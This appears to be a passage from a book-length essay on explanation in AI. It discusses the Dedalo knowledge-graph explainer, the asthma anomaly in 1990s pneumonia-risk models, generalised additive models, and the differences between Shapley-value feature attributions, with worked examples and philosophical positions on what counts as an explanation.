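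Making T compulsory would remove the inconsistency, but it wouldn't exclude bad explanations. The flagpole from Hempel's critics can fill all four places:

- A: the shadow is 15 metres long.
- P: the pole is 20 metres high.
- C: the ground is level and the sun is 53.1 degrees above the horizon.
- T: light travels in straight lines, and the laws of trigonometry hold.

Requiring A to come first would exclude this example, but not the barometer, whose reading drops before the storm. Tiddi and her colleagues say that two events need a shared context because otherwise we can't tell their correlation from a coincidence. This is a reasonable way to rule out coincidences, but burst pipes and skidding cars share a context too. A good knowledge graph would connect them through frost, which is what makes their correlation misleading.

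In a more awkward case from Dedalo's own results, the category "21st-century British children's literature" scored 0.35 for Radcliffe, the same as "Harry Potter". It also passed the second stage, with 12 paths to Radcliffe, compared with 10 for "Harry Potter". Both descriptions are true of the films, but only "Harry Potter" seems to have much to do with the searches. If J. K. Rowling had written the same books in Canada, we would have no reason to expect fewer people to look up the star of the films. To prefer "Harry Potter", we have to consider what would have happened if things had been different, and Dedalo never makes that comparison.

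The path through "portrays" passes this kind of test. If the studio had cast another boy, the films would presumably have come out anyway, but the searches would have been for him. Radcliffe's role therefore makes a difference to the searches, like the driver's speed on the icy bend. But Dedalo selected that path because of the structure of the graph, and we understand why it matters only because we know how films make actors famous.

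Events outside the graph offer a better way to test the explanation. In August 2008, Warner Bros. postponed the sixth film from November 2008 to July 2009. If the films cause the peaks, searches should have peaked in July 2009. That year's Under-20 World Cup took place in Egypt in September and October, so a peak caused by the tournament should have come in the autumn. The postponement resembles an intervention, because the studio presumably didn't base its decision on the number of searches for Radcliffe. It is an imperfect one, because the publicity moved with the film and either could have caused a peak in July.

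So the scheme describes the form of an explanation but doesn't define what makes one correct. It includes a theory, but doesn't require the theory to be true or the explanans to make a difference. Tiddi and her colleagues partly recognise this and suggest adding qualities such as validity and truth in future work. Using the scheme as a checklist still helped them see which part of an explanation Dedalo was missing.

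### Knowledge graphs after Dedalo

Dedalo explains patterns in data, and a group of similar predictions from a trained model is one such pattern. In a 2022 survey, *Knowledge Graphs as Tools for Explainable Machine Learning*, Tiddi and Stefan Schlobach examined systems that use graphs to make trained models easier to understand. They found that the graphs could improve understandability and accuracy, but the systems had difficulty handling noise and extracting the relevant knowledge efficiently. Dedalo had both problems, and it also depended on what people had happened to record. Tiddi had to leave out search terms related to tennis because DBpedia didn't give proper dates for the tournaments.

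The *Explanation Ontology*, from the Tetherless World laboratory at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, distinguishes types of explanation that different users might want. A case-based explanation, for example, supports a conclusion with similar past cases, while a contrastive one compares what happened with an alternative. The ontology states sufficiency conditions for each type in a formal language, so a program can infer which type an explanation belongs to if its record has the right parts. The vocabularies it lists as reused include an "Explanations Pattern Ontology", which appears to be the 2015 scheme.

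These conditions are sufficient to classify an explanation, but not to explain something. A contrastive explanation of the Radcliffe searches might compare a peak week with an ordinary week and cite the Under-20 World Cup as the difference. It would have the right parts for its type and still be wrong. In July 2022, Tiddi reviewed a later paper about the project, *Explanation Ontology*, and described its purpose as mostly to help system designers. The ontology suits that purpose because a designer has to know what kind of answer a doctor or patient needs before building a program to produce it.

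Other researchers questioned whether a graph is clear enough to explain anything. Romanenko et al. (2022) discuss the view that an ontology is itself an explanation because it makes a field's shared concepts explicit. Giancarlo Guizzardi and Nicola Guarino argue in *Explanation, Semantics, and Ontology* (2024) that symbolic models, including knowledge graphs, are not self-explanatory. A label such as "portrays" is readable but may leave most of its author's assumptions unstated. They propose ontological unpacking, which means identifying what in the world makes a statement true and representing it explicitly.

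"Daniel Radcliffe portrays Harry Potter" is true because Radcliffe performed in particular films, which a studio released on particular dates. The link between Radcliffe and Harry Potter in the graph has no date, so it is equally true in peak weeks and quiet weeks and can't explain the difference between them. If we unpack the link into the performances and releases behind it, the release dates become part of the context, and the connection with the peaks is much easier to see. This doesn't establish that the releases caused the searches, but it makes clear what somebody would have to check.

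Language models have since made the missing theory much easier to obtain, because almost any of them can write that people look up actors whose films have just come out. But a model may also invent facts. Luo and colleagues address this in *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (2025) by restricting a language model to paths that exist in a knowledge graph. A second, general-purpose model then draws its answer from several of these paths. In the 2015 scheme, the graph supplies C and a language model can supply T.

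This guarantees that the path is in the graph, and each link is true if the graph is accurate. The path from Radcliffe through London to the Under-20 World Cup could meet the same requirement. A language model could also provide a theory for that path, perhaps that tournaments make people curious about celebrities from the competing countries. All four places would then be filled, and no person would be involved who could notice that the theory was missing.

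## Asthma patients who seemed less likely to die of pneumonia

Almost anyone can supply the theory that Dedalo left out, because most people know why others look up film stars. In medicine, a missing part of an explanation is harder to notice and can do more harm. In the mid-1990s, a program derived from hospital records the rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia, but the rule described the records correctly, apparently because hospitals treated asthma patients more urgently.

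### Choosing patients to treat at home

The program belonged to a project that aimed to cut costs by identifying pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight prediction methods on 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals in the late 1980s, about 11% of whom died in hospital. The data included 46 findings per patient from the start of the stay, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers fitted the models to 9,847 cases and tested them on the other 4,352. The methods included a neural network, logistic regression (which converts a weighted sum of the findings into a probability) and a program that learned if-then rules. When the models picked out equal shares of the patients as likely survivors, their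 error rates differed by at most one percentage point.

*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the rule learner. One of its rules puts patients at low risk if they are under 23 and their blood oxygen pressure is above 47.5. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to such rules, because sending home a patient who will die is much worse than admitting one who would have recovered anyway. The researchers therefore penalised the first mistake more heavily. With equal penalties, the rules classified 90% of the test patients correctly, but 422 of the patients they put at low risk died. With a penalty of 30 to 1, they put 1,521 patients at low risk, of whom 15 died. This was about 1%, the rate the project's doctors considered appropriate. These rules classified only 45% of all patients correctly, because they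 put most of the survivors in the high-risk group.

The database contained only hospital patients, so the models could only predict who would die in hospital. To apply the predictions to treatment at home, Cooper and colleagues explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. Randomly assigning patients to hospital or home would have produced the ideal data, but the researchers rejected such a trial as unethical because some severely ill patients would have been treated at home.

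### What the doctors said about the rule

Neither of these papers mentions the asthma rule. Caruana, Lou and colleagues described it two decades later in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In their account, asthma patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the researchers asked the project's doctors about the rule at their next meeting. The doctors thought it was probably a true pattern. Hospitals probably admitted most patients with asthma immediately, possibly to intensive care. People with asthma probably also pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. This explanation was an informed guess, and the 2015 paper states it more confidently than the doctors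 did. The researchers could not confirm it from the 46 findings, because none of them records the treatment a patient received.

The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it for asthma, but they could not inspect the network for similar faults. If pregnant women with pneumonia also got especially aggressive treatment, for example, the network might recommend sending them home. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression. In that model, asthma also lowered the predicted risk of death, but they could see the weight and change it.

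### How treatment reverses the comparison

Here are some invented figures for a hospital in which doctors give most asthma patients intensive care:

| | Deaths with intensive care | Deaths without it | Share who get it | Observed deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 6% | 25% | 90% | 7.9% |
| No asthma | 4% | 14% | 20% | 12.0% |

The last column is an average of the two death rates, weighted by how many patients get each kind of care:

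asthma: 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 25% = 7.9%

no asthma: 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 14% = 12.0%.

Asthma patients do worse with intensive care and worse without it, but better overall. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

Intensive care lies on a causal path from asthma to survival, because doctors provide it in response to the patient's asthma. The overall figure therefore differs from the correlation between barometer readings and storms, which have a common cause. If the two groups are otherwise alike, giving somebody asthma would lower her risk of dying from 12.0% to 7.9%, as long as the hospital kept its current practice. By Woodward's definition, asthma would then be a cause of survival.

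We can separate the two effects by imagining that only 20% of asthma patients got intensive care, the same share as other patients. Their death rate would be 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 25% = 21.2%. So at equal levels of care, asthma adds 9.2 percentage points to the risk of death. The extra care takes away 13.3 points, which leaves asthma patients' risk 4.1 points below that of other patients.

The prediction becomes harmful when the hospital uses it to decide who gets intensive care. Suppose the hospital withholds intensive care from all asthma patients because they are "low risk", and their death rate rises to 25%. Among 1,000 of them, 250 would die instead of 79. The prediction of 7.9% was correct under the old practice of giving these patients intensive care, but the hospital ended that practice because of the prediction. If the hospital then retrained the model on its new records, asthma would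 appear dangerous, the patients would return to intensive care, and a later model could again rate them as low risk.

With these figures, asthma looks protective if more than about 68% of asthma patients get intensive care and harmful if fewer do, although the disease itself is the same. In Woodward's terms, the relationship between asthma and survival is not invariant under changes in who gets treatment.

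"This patient is at low risk because he has asthma" therefore has an explanandum and an explanans but lacks context. The sentence is true of patients whom the hospital treats as emergencies. A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient that way needs to know this, but the model has no variable for emergency treatment.

### A model that doctors could read and edit

For their 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues returned to the same 14,199 patients with a newer kind of model, a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions. It has the form

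g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 if she survives, so E[y] is the probability of death. The function g converts this probability p into log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). β₀ is the baseline, each fⱼ is a curve for one finding, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of findings. Logistic regression is the special case where there are no pairs and every curve is a straight line. The pneumonia model had 46 single terms and 10 pairs, and a doctor can look at each term as a graph.

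To get a patient's risk, we read one value off each graph, add these values to the baseline, and convert the total back into a probability. A total of about −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk. Age contributes about −0.27 for patients under 50 and about +0.35 at age 86. The difference of 0.62 multiplies the odds of death by roughly 1.9.

The model's readability did not make it less accurate on this task. Caruana and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Their model scored 0.857, slightly higher than logistic regression at 0.843 and random forests, which combine many decision trees, at 0.846.

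The asthma pattern appeared again, this time in a graph. With the invented figures, the asthma term would lower the log odds of death by 0.46, whereas among patients without intensive care, asthma raises them by 0.72. An expert can delete the term or redraw it so that asthma increases the risk. Deleting it would not be enough, because the model would then give asthma patients roughly the same 12% risk of death as everybody else, less than half of the 25% they face without intensive care. Redrawing the term requires a number, which has to come from someone with medical knowledge or from data about treatment.

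Caruana advises against removing asthma from the data before training. He doesn't explain why in detail, but without asthma the model could learn part of the pattern from related findings such as wheezing, where it would be harder to recognise. Keeping asthma in the data puts more of the pattern in a single term that somebody can edit.

The graphs also revealed oddities that nobody had noticed in the 1990s:

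- Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both seemed to lower the risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected early and aggressive treatment again, but recommended further investigation before changing the terms.
- The heart-rate curve had a strange shape because the database contained no rates between 40 and 120. It recorded normal and unmeasured values alike as zero, which applied to 91% of patients.
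- Risk jumped slightly at about age 67. Retirement might be the reason, through changes in activity or health insurance, but so might chance or some unmeasured variable.

Caruana and colleagues warn that the clarity of such graphs tempts people to read them causally. The graphs accurately explain the model's predictions, but the model still consists of correlations. Some curves would change if the researchers added other findings to the model or removed them.

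### Oh and Jin's argument

The asthma graph is part of the additive model's calculation, so there is little need to ask whether it explains the model faithfully, as we must with post-hoc explanations of most neural networks. The model also predicted deaths in the test group well. A doctor could still have drawn a dangerous conclusion about asthma from it.

Oh and Jin don't discuss this case, but it fits their argument about the X-ray networks. They argue that neither reliability nor faithfulness measures whether a model works the way the phenomenon does, and that this gap will remain no matter how good the model and the explanation become.

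Suppose one model represents asthma as protecting the lungs directly, and another represents it as leading to intensive care, which protects the patient. We can set up both models to predict death rates of 7.9% for patients with asthma and 12.0% for those without. They are then equally reliable on the present hospital's records, and we can describe each one faithfully. But they make different predictions about what will happen if asthma patients stop getting intensive care.

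A critic could reply that the two models would behave differently under a different treatment policy. Oh and Jin give a harder case, in which two models match the phenomenon on every possible input. One has the same internal structure as the phenomenon, and the other reaches the same outputs by a different route. Both are perfectly reliable and faithful. A scientist given the first model will form a true belief about the phenomenon's structure, but she would have had the same grounds for a false belief if given the second. Oh and Jin conclude that she is right by luck and doesn't have knowledge.

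This argument is convincing for mechanisms, but it needs a qualification for causal and counterfactual organisation, which Oh and Jin also count as structure. If a model correctly predicts what happens when somebody intervenes to set the inputs, we can learn from it which outcomes depend on which inputs. A model that correctly predicted deaths after doctors had assigned intensive care at random would support a claim about the effect of care, even if its internal workings were nothing like a lung. Oh and Jin can answer that the support comes from the experiment. The same accuracy on ordinary records would not justify the claim, and we need to know how the data arose to tell the two cases apart. Oh and Jin include interventions on the phenomenon among the outside sources that can close the gap, along with independent theory and evidence from systems whose structure is already known.

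### How things possibly work

The philosopher Emily Sullivan had taken a more favourable view of such models in work from 2022 and 2024, which Oh and Jin discuss. She distinguishes how-possibly explanations, which specify possible causes of a phenomenon, from how-actually explanations, which identify the real ones. She compares neural networks with the highly idealised models that scientists learn from even though they are false in many respects. A network with a suitable link to the world can help us understand how a phenomenon might come about, even if the network doesn't resemble its target.

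Oh and Jin accept this more modest ambition, but they argue that it also depends on outside knowledge. A faithful description of a model mixes useful clues with accidents of the training data and provides no way to tell them apart. It becomes a hypothesis worth investigating only when somebody connects it with existing theory or other evidence, or finds a way to test it. Oh and Jin agree with Sullivan that a model can suggest possible explanations, and they read Sullivan as also relying on resources from outside the model to connect it with the world.

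In the pneumonia project, the doctors suggested two how-possibly explanations for the rule, fast treatment and early arrival at the hospital. The idea that asthma protects the lungs would also have fitted the rule, but it conflicted with what they knew about asthma. The suspicion about chest pain and chronic lung disease is also a how-possibly explanation. To turn it into a how-actually explanation, researchers would have to find out how hospitals treated those patients and whether the treatment accounts for the difference in deaths.

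### When accuracy may be enough

A doctor treating a patient may not need to know how the disease works. Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, argue that in daily practice, a program's accuracy is usually enough to justify following its advice. A doctor may use the most accurate tool available even if its framework later turns out to be wrong. They think causal explanation matters mainly for future patients, because it helps researchers improve the tools.

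Medical history gives this view some support. Citrus fruit prevented scurvy in sailors long before anyone knew why. The philosopher Alex London, whom Pierce and colleagues discuss, argues that medicine often finds effective treatments before it understands how they work. A plausible mechanism can also mislead. Dopamine increases urine production, so doctors used to give it to patients to prevent acute kidney injury. Randomised trials later associated it with more kidney injury and more deaths.

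The pneumonia model accurately predicted deaths under existing hospital care, but the project wanted to decide who should get that care. The model was dangerous for that purpose, so it is not the counterexample it may appear to be. Caruana points out that an insurer could reasonably use the model as it stood. An insurer forecasting how many asthma patients will survive under current treatment should use the equivalent of the 7.9%, and correcting the asthma term would make its forecasts worse.

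Pierce and colleagues can therefore accept the pneumonia case. They warn that a prediction from associations may fail when circumstances change, such as in a different hospital, and that overall accuracy can hide errors about exceptional patients. They also want to know exactly what a program predicts. In one review they cite, models that predicted acute kidney injury used 44 different definitions of it. "Low risk" is similarly ambiguous if one person takes it to mean a low risk of dying after admission and another that the patient can go home. Pierce and colleagues endorse London's recommendation that regulators restrict machine-learning systems to specific tasks for which their accuracy has empirical support.

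Some philosophers have since asked for more than accuracy. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (Mattioli and Pelillo, 2026) reviews arguments on both sides but presents no new patient data. Christian Herzog disagrees with London and holds that trust in medical AI also requires justification, transparency and accountability. Florian Boge and Axel Mosig want explanations from medical AI to include causal hypotheses that researchers can test. Another concern is automation bias, in which doctors follow a program too readily because it usually performs well. A doctor who had seen the pneumonia model make hundreds of correct predictions might be slow to question its advice about an asthma patient.

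Mattioli and Pelillo also describe Federica Russo and Jon Williamson's proposal that a causal claim in medicine needs evidence of both a statistical dependence and a mechanism. Neither "asthma protects people with pneumonia" nor "dopamine protects the kidneys" would have met this standard. The asthma claim had statistical support but no mechanism in the lungs, while the dopamine claim had a plausible mechanism but was contradicted by patient outcomes. The standard applies to causal claims, though, and a physician can use an accurate forecast without making one. Mattioli and Pelillo think the requirement should depend on the task. A list of influential findings may be enough to communicate a risk, but a doctor who has to justify an intervention needs an explanation in terms of mechanisms or of what would happen otherwise.

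Caruana (2017), in slides for another talk, insists that a human expert must be able to understand and edit a medical model before anyone uses it, however well it scores on test data. The alternative is to test the advice itself, as in a trial that Cooper and colleagues proposed. The trial would give the prediction program to randomly chosen doctors and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. If patients whose doctors had the program did at least as well and more of them stayed at home, this would be evidence that the program was useful, even if nobody understood it.

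Such a trial would test accuracy at the right task, but any mistake would harm patients. With the invented figures, if doctors followed the uncorrected model and withheld intensive care from 100 asthma patients, about 25 would die instead of 8. The trial might also miss the harm if asthma patients were few and the other patients did well. The project's doctors recognised the danger in a meeting, without a trial, because they could read the rule and knew how hospitals treated asthma.

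## Two feature attributions for one prediction

Nobody can read a large neural network the way the doctors read the asthma rule, so developers often add a feature attribution, a post-hoc explanation that gives each input, or feature, a share of the credit for the output. A display might show that a patient's age added 0.2 to her risk score and that her blood pressure subtracted 0.1.

A popular way to calculate such shares is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's gains among its members. The two common ways to apply it to a trained model can give different shares even for a program that simply returns one of its inputs.

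### How to divide the credit

Imagine that the members of a group join it one at a time, and that we note how much the group's gains go up with each arrival. The order matters, because a second plumber usually adds less than the first, so we average over every possible order. In a group of n, the Shapley value of member i is

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum covers all n! orders, S contains the members who joined before i, and v(S) is what the members of S can gain without the others. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) explain in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that much of the method's appeal comes from a uniqueness theorem. According to the theorem, no other division meets a set of reasonable conditions. Two of these are that the shares add up to the total and that a member who never adds anything gets nothing.

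For a trained model, the members are the features, and v(S) is the output we would expect if we knew only the features in S. The model can't run with an input missing, so we fill in the missing features with values from other cases and average the outputs. Suppose we know that a patient is 80 and leave out her blood pressure. With independent draws, we take blood pressures from patients of all ages, while with conditional draws we take them only from other patients who are 80. Many papers call independent draws "marginal" or "interventional", and conditional draws "observational". The uniqueness theorem doesn't help us choose between them, because it applies only after we have defined v.

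### A program that ignores one input

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with a very small program:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁.

Each input is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and in the data x₂ always equals x₁. This could happen if a hospital recorded the same yes-or-no answer in two columns. We want to explain why the output is 1 for the case (1, 1). The average output is 0.5, so we have a difference of 0.5 to divide between the two inputs.

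| What we know | Expected output, independent draws | Expected output, conditional draws |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only when we know x₂ alone. With independent draws, x₁ could still be 0 or 1, so we expect 0.5. With conditional draws, we look only at cases where x₂ is 1, and x₁ is also 1 in all of them, so we expect 1.

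There are two orders in which the inputs can join. Independent draws give

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5

φ₂ = ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0,

where the first term is for the order in which the input joins first. Conditional draws give

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25

φ₂ = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25.

Both pairs add up to 0.5, and both are correct. The independent draws show which inputs the program uses. If we set x₂ to 0 and leave x₁ alone, the output is still 1. The conditional draws show which inputs contain information about the output, given the patterns in the data, and somebody who knows only x₂ can predict the output perfectly.

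Conditional draws can give x₂ credit even when it is an imperfect copy of x₁. In a version of the example in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), x₂ matches x₁ only with probability p. If p is 0.9, conditional draws give x₁ an attribution of 0.3 and x₂ 0.2. If p is 0.5, x₂ contains no information about x₁, so its attribution is 0. With independent draws, x₂'s attribution is 0 for any p.

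We can also keep the exact copies and change the program. All three programs in the next table give the same output on every case in the data, so training could have produced any of them.

| Program | Shares of x₁ and x₂, independent draws | Shares of x₁ and x₂, conditional draws |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| x₂ | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| (x₁ + x₂) / 2 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

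Conditional draws can't distinguish the three programs, because they use only cases that occur in the data.

### Loans and genes

Janzing and colleagues think independent draws are right for explaining a program. They distinguish a real feature, such as a patient's age, from the number typed into the program. Changing the typed number is an intervention that leaves the other inputs unchanged, regardless of how the patient's real features affect one another. SHAP, a widely used method and software package that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, was defined using conditional draws. These are hard to calculate, so the software approximated them with independent draws. Janzing and colleagues argued that the approximation was correct and the definition was wrong, and they warned other researchers against "improving" the software to match the definition.

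Sundararajan and Najmi tried conditional draws on a model that predicts the progress of diabetes from ten features. The model used only three of them, but the other seven also got credit. If a hospital had deliberately kept sex out of a model, readers of such attributions could wrongly conclude that the model used it. The researchers also found that a tiny amount of random noise in the data made all ten shares identical. With noise, no two patients have exactly the same value for any feature, so knowing any one value leaves only the patient whose prediction we are explaining.

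Independent draws are flawed in a different way because they combine values that never occur together, such as x₁ = 0 with x₂ = 1. With real data, they might produce a patient who is both male and pregnant. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) points out that the model then has to extrapolate to regions where it had little or no training data. Its outputs there affect the attribution, even if no real patient will ever be in such a region.

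Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice of attribution should depend on its purpose. They trained a model to predict which borrowers would default on a loan, and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value. They then set the features to their average values one at a time, starting from the top of the ranking. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when the ranking came from independent draws. This makes sense because changing a feature that the model ignores doesn't lower the applicant's predicted risk.

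Their other experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia. The researchers simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of these genes, and trained a model that tends to select one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Conditional draws identified more of the 40 because they also gave credit to genes that the model had left out. This helps in choosing genes to test in the laboratory. But if x₁ were a gene that affected the response and x₂ a gene that only rose and fell with it, conditional draws would credit both equally, so an attribution that is true to the data may not identify the cause.

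Giving credit to an unused feature can be useful. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) mentions redlining, in which lenders refuse loans to certain neighbourhoods and so discriminate by race without recording anybody's race. Conditional draws could give race some credit here, and a regulator might want to know that. The regulator would still need to know that the program never received race as an input, because the remedy is to address its use of neighbourhoods.

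### When an attribution is no better than a guess

A loan applicant or a doctor often wants to know how the output would respond to a change. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove that many attributions can be useless for this. Their theorem covers methods that meet two conditions:

- **Completeness:** the shares add up to the difference between the output and its average, or its value at some chosen baseline.
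- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, then each feature gets the share it would get from its own term alone.

SHAP with independent draws meets both conditions, as does integrated gradients, which adds up the output's slope along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input. SHAP with conditional draws violates the linearity condition in the worked example, because it gives x₂ 0.25 even though x₂'s own term is zero.

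The theorem also assumes that the inputs vary continuously and that the class of possible models is moderately rich, so that a model's behaviour near one case doesn't determine its behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks easily satisfy the second assumption.

Here is a small illustration with two invented models, which predict the benefit of a drug from the dose in milligrams:

```
Model A:  benefit = dose
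Model B:  benefit = 3 × dose    up to 2 mg
          benefit = 8 − dose    above 2 mg
```

A patient takes 4 mg of a drug, and both models predict a benefit of 4. With no drug, both predict 0. If we use no drug as the baseline, completeness requires both attributions to give the dose a share of 4. But if the doctor raises the dose to 5 mg, the predicted benefit rises to 5 in model A and falls to 3 in model B. If we added a term for the patient's age to both models, the dose would still have a share of 4, by linearity.

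Suppose the doctor uses a rule to decide from the attribution whether a higher dose would help. The attribution is the same for both models, so the rule gives the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong for one of them. More generally, the theorem shows that in the worst case such a rule is no better than random guessing, because it detects real effects no more often than it raises false alarms.

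The theorem is a worst-case result, and a doctor who knew that the predicted benefit never falls as the dose rises could rule out model B. The theorem doesn't apply to the worked example with x₁ and x₂, because those inputs are only ever 0 or 1. As a simple remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what we want to know and running the model repeatedly on changed inputs. In the dose example, the doctor could enter 5 mg and look at the prediction.

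### Methods that disagree

Shapley values are only one family of attributions. Another method, LIME, alters the input in many small ways and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. Such methods often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction, which Krishna and colleagues named the "disagreement problem" in 2022. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation between two explanations below 0.5, where 1 would mean that the methods ranked the features identically.

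Researchers have not found a method that ends the disagreement. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every such attribution depends on assumptions, such as how to fill in absent features and what baseline to compare the case with. They propose a ten-item checklist so that studies report these assumptions along with the attribution. They also think it usually makes little sense to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct. That seems too strong when the question is definite. If we want to know whether the program uses x₂, only the first of the two shares, 0.25 and 0, is misleading.

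SHAP and integrated gradients both meet the two conditions of the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, but meeting them doesn't guarantee an answer to the doctor's question. The survey instead describes the theorem as proof that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements, and that disagreement is therefore unavoidable.

*The Attribution Impossibility*, by the independent researchers Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), proves a result closer to the survey's description. No ranking of collinear features, such as x₁ and its copy x₂, can be faithful, stable and complete. The table of three programs gives an idea of why. One training run might produce the program x₁, and the next might produce x₂. A faithful ranking would have to change between the runs, so it wouldn't be stable. A ranking that called the two features equal would be stable but incomplete, because it would leave them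 unranked.

Caraker and colleagues checked their results with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, which protects well against logical errors but not against poorly chosen definitions. Their remedy is to average SHAP values over many trained models. For the programs x₁ and x₂, the average with independent draws is 0.25 for each input, the same as with conditional draws. This average is a stable description of what training tends to produce, but a hospital normally uses one model, and its doctors may want to know about that one.

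### Does an explanation have to be true?

Philosophers disagree about whether any of these attributions are explanations. In *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, Knoks and Raleigh compare several positions, including those of Andrés Páez, Will Fleisher and Juan Durán.

Páez holds that "both explanans and explanandum must be true". Methods like LIME replace the network with a simpler model that matches it only roughly and only for some inputs, so their account of the network is strictly false. Páez compares this to using Newton's physics to explain why a bridge collapsed. An engineer can use Newton's laws to understand the collapse, but Páez denies that this is an explanation. By his standard, the calculation for the icy bend doesn't explain the skid either, because it treats the car as a single block.

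Both attributions in the worked example are exact. x₂ gets 0 with independent draws and 0.25 with conditional draws, so Páez's requirement gives us no reason to prefer one to the other. Yet only the independent draws reflect what made the program print 1. With conditional draws, x₂ gets 0.25 because it is a good predictor of the output, as a barometer is of storms. Truth may be necessary for an explanation, but to choose between these attributions we must also require that the explanans make a difference to the output.

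Approximation is hard to avoid when explaining real networks, but we could try to satisfy Páez by stating the error in the claim. "For inputs near this one, the simple model matches the network to within 0.02" can be checked and found literally true. Páez could answer that this sentence describes how similar the two models are and doesn't give the reason for the network's output.

Fleisher is more optimistic. He holds that a person understands why something happened if she accepts an explanation that contains information about the relevant causal patterns and can use that information. Scientists often get such information from idealised models that leave out or distort many details, and Fleisher thinks LIME's simple models work similarly. He therefore sees no reason in principle to reject imperfectly faithful explanations.

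This view does distinguish the two attributions. Someone who learns that x₂ gets 0 will correctly expect that changing x₂ makes no difference, while someone who takes 0.25 as a description of the program will wrongly expect the output to drop. An idealisation may leave things out, but the 0.25 attribution would get the causal pattern wrong. The share of 4 for the drug dose is a harder case for Fleisher, because it is accurate but leaves out whether the benefit is rising or falling at 4 mg, which the doctor needs to know.

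Knoks and Raleigh lean towards the optimists but raise a general form of this problem. An economist who simplifies a model of a market knows what she has left out and can judge whether it matters. But we usually don't know how a neural network gets from input to output, so we can't tell which omissions from a simplified model of it are harmless.

Durán sets stricter conditions in *Dissecting scientific explanation in AI (sXAI)*. He requires an explanans, an explanandum and an explanatory relation between them, and he objects that people have long mistaken classifications for explanations. He wants this relation to be objective. In his view, a doctor and a patient may need different information, but that affects how we give an explanation, not what makes something an explanation. He also requires a formal connection between a post-hoc method and the network it is supposed to explain, and complains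 that nobody specifies what this connection is. Without it, he argues, the method is no better than Ptolemy's astronomy, which reproduced the apparent backward motion of the planets without explaining it.

We can meet Durán's conditions in the worked example. The explanandum is that the program printed 1, the explanans is that x₁ was 1, and the relation is the formula f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. This explains the output completely without Shapley values. The Shapley values, 0.5 and 0, summarise what we already know from the formula, relative to the average output. Alone, they would give us each input's share but not the rule that connects the inputs to the output.

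A large network does have a formula, with perhaps billions of weights. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argue that we can explain its output in Hempel's way, with the network's configuration as the law and the input as the particular condition. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, doubt that a network's configuration counts as a law. Even if it does, nobody could grasp the resulting derivation, so this reply satisfies Durán's conditions without providing the understanding that Páez and Fleisher care about.

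Boge and Mosig (2025) take a middle position in *Put it to the Test*. They think researchers can develop explanations from attributions by combining them with background knowledge and testing the result, but they don't claim that attributions are typically explanations themselves. For example, if two correlated genes receive equal shares, researchers could form a hypothesis for each gene and decide between them by switching off one gene at a time.

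### Criteria for robust explanations

Most networks have no short formula against which we could check an attribution. Schuster and Boge therefore propose to test whether explanations are robust, on the principle that independent methods are unlikely to share the same error. They offer two criteria:

- **Explanatory robustness:** different methods with the same goal should give the same explanation of the same model or prediction, and different explanations of different ones.
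- **Explanation method robustness:** a single method should give similar explanations of similar models or predictions, and distinct explanations of distinct ones.

For two predictions z and z′, the first half of the second criterion is

if d′(z, z′) < ε, then d(X(z), X(z′)) < δ.

X(z) is the method's explanation of z, d′ and d measure how far apart two predictions or two explanations are, and the user chooses the tolerances ε and δ to suit the situation. Schuster and Boge allow some exceptions to the requirement that different predictions get different explanations, since two different predictions may occasionally deserve the same one.

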